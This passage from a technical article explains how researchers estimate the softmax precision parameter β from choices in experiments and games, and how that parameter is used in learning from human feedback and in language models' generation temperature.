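If the person had picked the better bet all 20 times, every increase in β would make the data more probable, so the estimate would be infinite. The data would still make low values unlikely, since the chance of 20 correct choices is 5% at β = 1.34. A person who gained less than $15 would get a negative estimate, which researchers usually replace with zero. Bland and Turocy compare medians in their simulations because a single infinite estimate makes an average infinite.

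If a person never errs, the experimenter can solve this problem by offering harder choices, with smaller payoff gaps. The formula for the standard error implies that a choice is most informative about β when the payoff gap is about 2.4/β, where people err about 8% of the time. Even if every gap is this size, reducing the standard error to 10% of β takes about 230 choices. The experimenter also needs a rough estimate of β beforehand to choose the gaps.

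### Estimates from a game

A researcher fits β in a game by calculating the logit equilibrium for each value of β and comparing its probabilities with the observed play. McKelvey and Palfrey fitted data from several earlier experiments this way, including Jack Ochs's matching pennies game with X = 4, where the Nash equilibrium is 50% Up and 80% Right.

Bland and Turocy reproduced these estimates and added a second set using a quicker method. They calculated what each option would have earned against the opponent's observed play, then fitted softmax to those payoffs without solving for an equilibrium.

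| Rounds | Up | Right | β, equilibrium method | β, observed-payoff method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 52.7% | 63.4% | 1.86 | 1.01 |
| 17–32 | 57.3% | 60.7% | 1.57 | 1.52 |
| 33–48 | 61.0% | 69.8% | 3.31 | 3.34 |
| 49–52 | 45.5% | 71.5% | ∞ | 0 |

With the equilibrium method, β tends to rise with experience, though not steadily. The estimate for the last four rounds is infinite only because the Nash equilibrium is closer to the data than any other logit equilibrium. It does not mean that the players had stopped making errors, since Column played Right 71.5% of the time instead of the 80% predicted by the Nash equilibrium.

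The observed-payoff method estimates β as zero for the same rounds. Against Column's actual play, Up would have earned Row 1.14 points per round and Down 0.72, yet Row played Up less than half the time. Left would have earned Column 0.55 points and Right 0.46, yet Column mostly played Right. Both players chose the less profitable option more often, and no positive β fits that behaviour. Near a Nash mixture, the options earn almost the same, so a small change in play can reverse which one is better. Bland and Turocy show that in this game the method's estimate can correspond to completely random play however close the players are to the Nash equilibrium.

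A fitted β also predicts later play only moderately well. The β of 1.57 fitted to rounds 17–32 predicts that Row plays Up 61% of the time and Column plays Right 59% of the time. In rounds 33–48, Row played Up 61% of the time, but Column played Right 70% of the time. The Nash equilibrium predictions would have missed both observed figures by about ten percentage points.

Researchers use the observed-payoff method because equilibria of large games take a long time to compute. Turocy (2016), in *Doing statistical game theory*, put the practical limit for the equilibrium method at perhaps 100 strategies in total. But the quicker method can produce false differences between estimates. Bland and Turocy simulated bidders with β = 16 in two auctions, one with slightly higher prizes. The median estimate from the equilibrium method was 16.1 in the low-prize auction and 16.2 in the high-prize one. The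 observed-payoff method gave 12.9 and 15.0, so a researcher using it might conclude that lower prizes make people more careless.

### How precise and stable the estimates are

Simulations with a known β show how much an estimate varies by chance. Turocy simulated 100 pairs of players, each pair playing Ochs's game 50 times with β = 1.5. The estimates from the equilibrium method averaged 1.50 but ranged from 0 to 5.17, with a standard deviation of 0.78. The players chose Up 29 times and Right 37 times in the sample with the highest estimate, and Up 25 times and Right 29 times in one of the samples with an estimate of zero.

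In simulations by Virk and colleagues, the error in an estimated temperature shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so halving the error takes four times as much data. Ochs's experiment had far more than 50 plays per block. The log-likelihood that McKelvey and Palfrey report for rounds 1–16 matches Turocy's calculation if there were 1,280 plays, not the 2,048 Turocy assumed. With 1,280 independent plays, the standard error near β = 1.5 would be about 0.15. The estimate's fall from 1.86 to 1.57 could then be chance, but its rise to 3.31 is almost certainly too large to be.

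Psychologists often check a measure's stability by testing people twice and correlating the results. Noisy estimates can make this correlation low even if people's β has not changed. Suppose the true values have a standard deviation of 0.5 across pairs of players and never change, and each session gives an estimate as noisy as in Turocy's simulation. The two sessions' estimates would then correlate at only about 0.29. Four times as many plays per session would raise the correlation to 0.62. A researcher therefore has to compare a retest correlation with the highest value that the amount of data allows.

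Choices by the same person also tend to resemble one another, which makes the usual standard errors too small. Suppose 20 people make 50 choices each, and any two choices by the same person have a correlation of 0.1. The 1,000 choices then contain about as much information as 170 independent ones, and the true standard error is 2.4 times the reported one.

Westveld and Hoff (2010) found that players' errors in the centipede game changed with practice and were correlated within each person. In the version that Goeree and colleagues describe, the first player can either end the game by taking $4 and leaving $1 for the other player, or pass. The second player can then end it by taking $8 and leaving $2, or pass, and the sums keep growing. A player who cares only about money and reasons backwards from the last turn should end the game at once, but fewer than 10% of people do so in laboratory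 experiments. Westveld and Hoff's model fitted better when it allowed players' errors to change with repeated play. A single β for a whole session would have averaged over this learning.

### Units and stakes

McKelvey and Palfrey converted payoffs into US cents at 1982 prices, so their estimates of β are per 1982 cent. In Ochs's game, a point was worth 0.28 cents to Row and 1.11 cents to Column. A β of 1.86 per 1982 cent therefore describes the same behavior as 0.52 per point for Row and 2.07 per point for Column. Bland and Turocy's estimate of 1.23 for a game by Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura is per experimental point, so comparing it with the others requires knowing how much money a point was worth.

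The estimates are not comparable even when payoffs are in the same currency. Turocy lists McKelvey and Palfrey's values for two other games, one by Barry O'Neill and one by Amnon Rapoport and Richard Boebel. The last column of the table below multiplies β by the gap between a player's best and worst payoffs.

| Game | Largest payoff gap (1982 cents) | β per cent | β × gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ochs, rounds 1–48 | 1.1 | 1.57 to 3.31 | 1.7 to 3.7 |
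| O'Neill | 9.1 | about 1.3 | about 12 |
| Rapoport and Boebel | 11.4 | about 0.25 | about 2.9 |

When payoffs are measured in cents, Ochs's players look the most precise. Relative to what they could win or lose, O'Neill's players were far more precise than the others. Under softmax, they would choose a certain win over a certain loss with odds of about 140,000 to one, compared with 17 to one for Rapoport and Boebel's players. The right comparison depends on whether the noise in people's choices is a fixed number of cents or grows with the stakes.

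McKelvey, Palfrey and Roberto Weber tested whether β stays constant as payoffs change in *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games* (2000). If β per unit of money is constant, multiplying every payoff by four has the same effect as multiplying β by four. In a game like Ochs's with β = 1 per point, quadrupling the payoffs should reduce Row's use of Up from 72% to 65% and raise Column's use of Right from 61% to 77%. If noise grows in proportion to the stakes, these frequencies should not change. Their experiments used several games of this kind and gave little support to a constant β.

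Attitudes to risk also change what β measures. A 2002 study of matching pennies by Goeree and colleagues found that adding risk aversion to the logit equilibrium explained play very well, with similar levels of risk aversion across games, auctions and lottery choices. If people are risk-averse, equal differences in money are not equal differences in utility. Suppose utility is the square root of the payoff in dollars and β = 1 per unit of utility. A person then picks $4 over $1 73% of the time, but $100 over $97 only 54% of the time. A researcher who assumed that utility was proportional to money would estimate β as 0.33 per dollar from the small sums and 0.05 from the large ones.

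### Differences between people

*Homogeneity Bias* points out that researchers usually estimate one temperature from the pooled play of many people, although their error rates probably differ. Pooling lowers the estimate of β, the inverse temperature. Suppose half the people have β = 0.5 per dollar and half have β = 4. When one option pays $1 more, the two groups choose it 62% and 98% of the time, which averages 80%. A single softmax rule that gives 80% has β = 1.4, well below the average β of 2.25.

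When one option pays $3 more, the same people choose it 91% of the time on average, and the single β that fits is 0.77. The estimate falls by almost half when the stakes triple, even though each person's β is unchanged. Differences between people could explain part of the failure that McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber observed. They found that the model fitted significantly better when β could vary between players.

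Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2009), in *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*, compared two ways to model such differences. In one, β varies between players, and everyone knows how it is distributed. In the other, players underestimate how well others respond to payoffs. In the cognitive hierarchy, an extreme case of the second model, each player assumes that everyone else thinks fewer steps ahead. They found clear evidence in their experiments that people respond noisily to payoffs, and evidence in some games that people differ in precision and underestimate others.

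A player who often picks a poor option may be careless, or may be responding precisely to a wrong belief about what opponents will do. These two explanations lead to different temperature estimates from the same choices. The logit equilibrium counts all such choices as noise, so part of a high estimated temperature may be due to wrong beliefs.

### Temperature in human feedback

People may give an AI system more reliable feedback in some forms than in others. Gaurav Ghosal and co-authors studied this in 2022 for comparisons, demonstrations and corrections. A developer can estimate β for each form on practice tasks with known rewards. Suppose people have β = 2 when they compare two routes, but β = 0.5 when they demonstrate a route with a clumsy joystick. If one route's reward is higher by 1, a comparison supports that route with odds of 7.4 to 1 and a demonstration with odds of 1.6 to 1. Four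 demonstrations then provide as much evidence as one comparison. A system that assumed β = 2 for both would give a single demonstration as much influence as a comparison.

The noise may also depend on the situation. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) replaces the constant β with a function of the state the person is in, so a driver can be precise on a motorway and erratic in a car park. Behaviour then reveals only the product of two functions, one for the person's precision and one for the cost of each state. If the product is (1 + x)(2 + x), where x describes the state, one person's behaviour does not show which factor is the cost.

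A second person with the same goal can resolve this. If that person's product is (1 + x)(5 + x), the shared factor 1 + x must be the cost, up to scale. Lerner's program recovered the correct values from simulated behaviour in a small grid world. Lerner planned to test the method on recordings of 88 people playing a cooking game but did not do so, so it has not yet been tested on real people.

In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) go further and give every comparison its own β. They were concerned with errors like the one in the Linda problem. After reading that Linda is a philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

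For each comparison, a language model acting as a judge estimates the probability D that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. The method then sets

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))),

where θ is the level of D at which β is one half and k controls how sharply β falls around it. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, for example, a choice with D = 0.2 gets β = 0.95, and one with D = 0.8 gets β = 0.05. The reward model learns little from comparisons with a low β.

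The researchers turned two collections of questions about cognitive biases into pairs of answers, one correct and one biased. They simulated human raters by marking the biased answer as preferred in a set share of comparisons, usually three out of four. They trained a reward model on these labels, used it to train the language model Mistral-7B, and measured how often Mistral-7B answered new questions correctly. Before this training, it was right 42.4% of the time on the larger collection. The table shows the results after training.

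| Biased labels per correct label | β = 1 for every comparison | β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With three biased labels per correct one, other fixed values of β from 0.1 to 0.9 did as badly as β = 1, as did a β drawn at random for each question. This is because, with a fixed β, the reward model fits the labels by scoring the biased answer log(3)/β higher than the correct one. Changing β changes the size of this gap but not which answer scores higher. With different values of β, the correct answer scores higher only if the labels that favour it have more than three times the β of the labels that favour the biased answer. For example, if β is 0.9 for the correct labels and 0.1 for the biased ones, the reward model scores the correct answer about 1.7 higher.

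The method therefore uses β to weight how far a label is trusted, not to estimate noise. Raters who choose the biased answer three times out of four are not noisy versions of people who prefer the correct one, because under softmax even the noisiest such person would choose the correct answer at least half the time. The information used to correct the score comes from the judge and from questions with known answers, which the researchers used to choose k and θ. They also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the types of bias on which the judge was systematically wrong, and reversed its scores for those types.

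The results depend heavily on how often the judge is right. For the 21 types of bias on which it was right more than 85% of the time, accuracy was more than 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the four types on which it was right less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point. Horter and colleagues conclude from another test that the method tolerates a noisy judge. But that test only recalculated the values of β after adding noise to the judge's scores, without training new models on them.

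On the smaller collection, the trained model was right 49.2% of the time, compared with 9–10% for a fixed β. It was also 8.3 points better than the untrained model, but with only 21 test questions this difference was not statistically significant. A second language model, Qwen3-8B, improved from 45.8% to 60.0% on the larger collection. The gains are convincing for simulated biases that a judge can recognise. Real raters may have biases that the judge shares, and a low β would then go to labels that should not get one.

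### Temperature in language models

Researchers can fit β to a language model's choices as they do to a person's, and they can often read the choice probabilities directly instead of collecting many samples. But the estimate depends partly on the generation temperature, which is an adjustable setting. Suppose a model answers with a single word and picks a bet worth $1 more 88% of the time at a generation temperature of 1, so that β is 2 per dollar. At a generation temperature of 0.5, the odds are squared, the model picks the better bet 98% of the time, and β is 4. At a generation temperature of 0, the model always gives its most likely answer, and β is infinite if that answer is always the better bet. An estimate for a language model therefore has no clear meaning without both the generation temperature and the payoff unit. The wording of the question may matter too, since it can change the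 probabilities before the generation temperature applies.

### From measured noise to the selector's setting

An estimate of β cannot also be used to set λ, the inverse selection temperature, because the best λ depends on where the scores are wrong. The simulated raters of Horter and colleagues chose the biased answer 75% of the time. If other raters chose the correct answer 75% of the time, maximum likelihood would give the same estimate for both groups, with β times the gap in score equal to 1.1. Suppose a selector then picks between the two answers, starting from equal base probabilities. If it uses scores from the raters who prefer correct answers, the top-scoring answer is always correct, so the best λ is infinite. If it uses scores from the biased raters, the top-scoring answer is always wrong, so the best nonnegative λ is zero.

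An estimate of β can help a developer correct the scores. Suppose raters compare two answers, D and E, with a reference answer that has a utility of 0. D wins 12 of 16 comparisons and E wins 280 of 400. With β = 1, their estimated utilities are 1.10 and 0.85, with standard errors of 0.58 and 0.11. If true utilities have a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, shrinkage reduces the estimates to 0.47 for D and 0.81 for E, so the selector should return E.

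If the raters are more careful and β is 4, the same wins and losses imply smaller differences in utility and smaller errors. The corrected estimates are 0.25 for D and 0.21 for E, so the selector should return D. The human temperature changes which answer is best, but the selector does not gain by choosing at random in either case.
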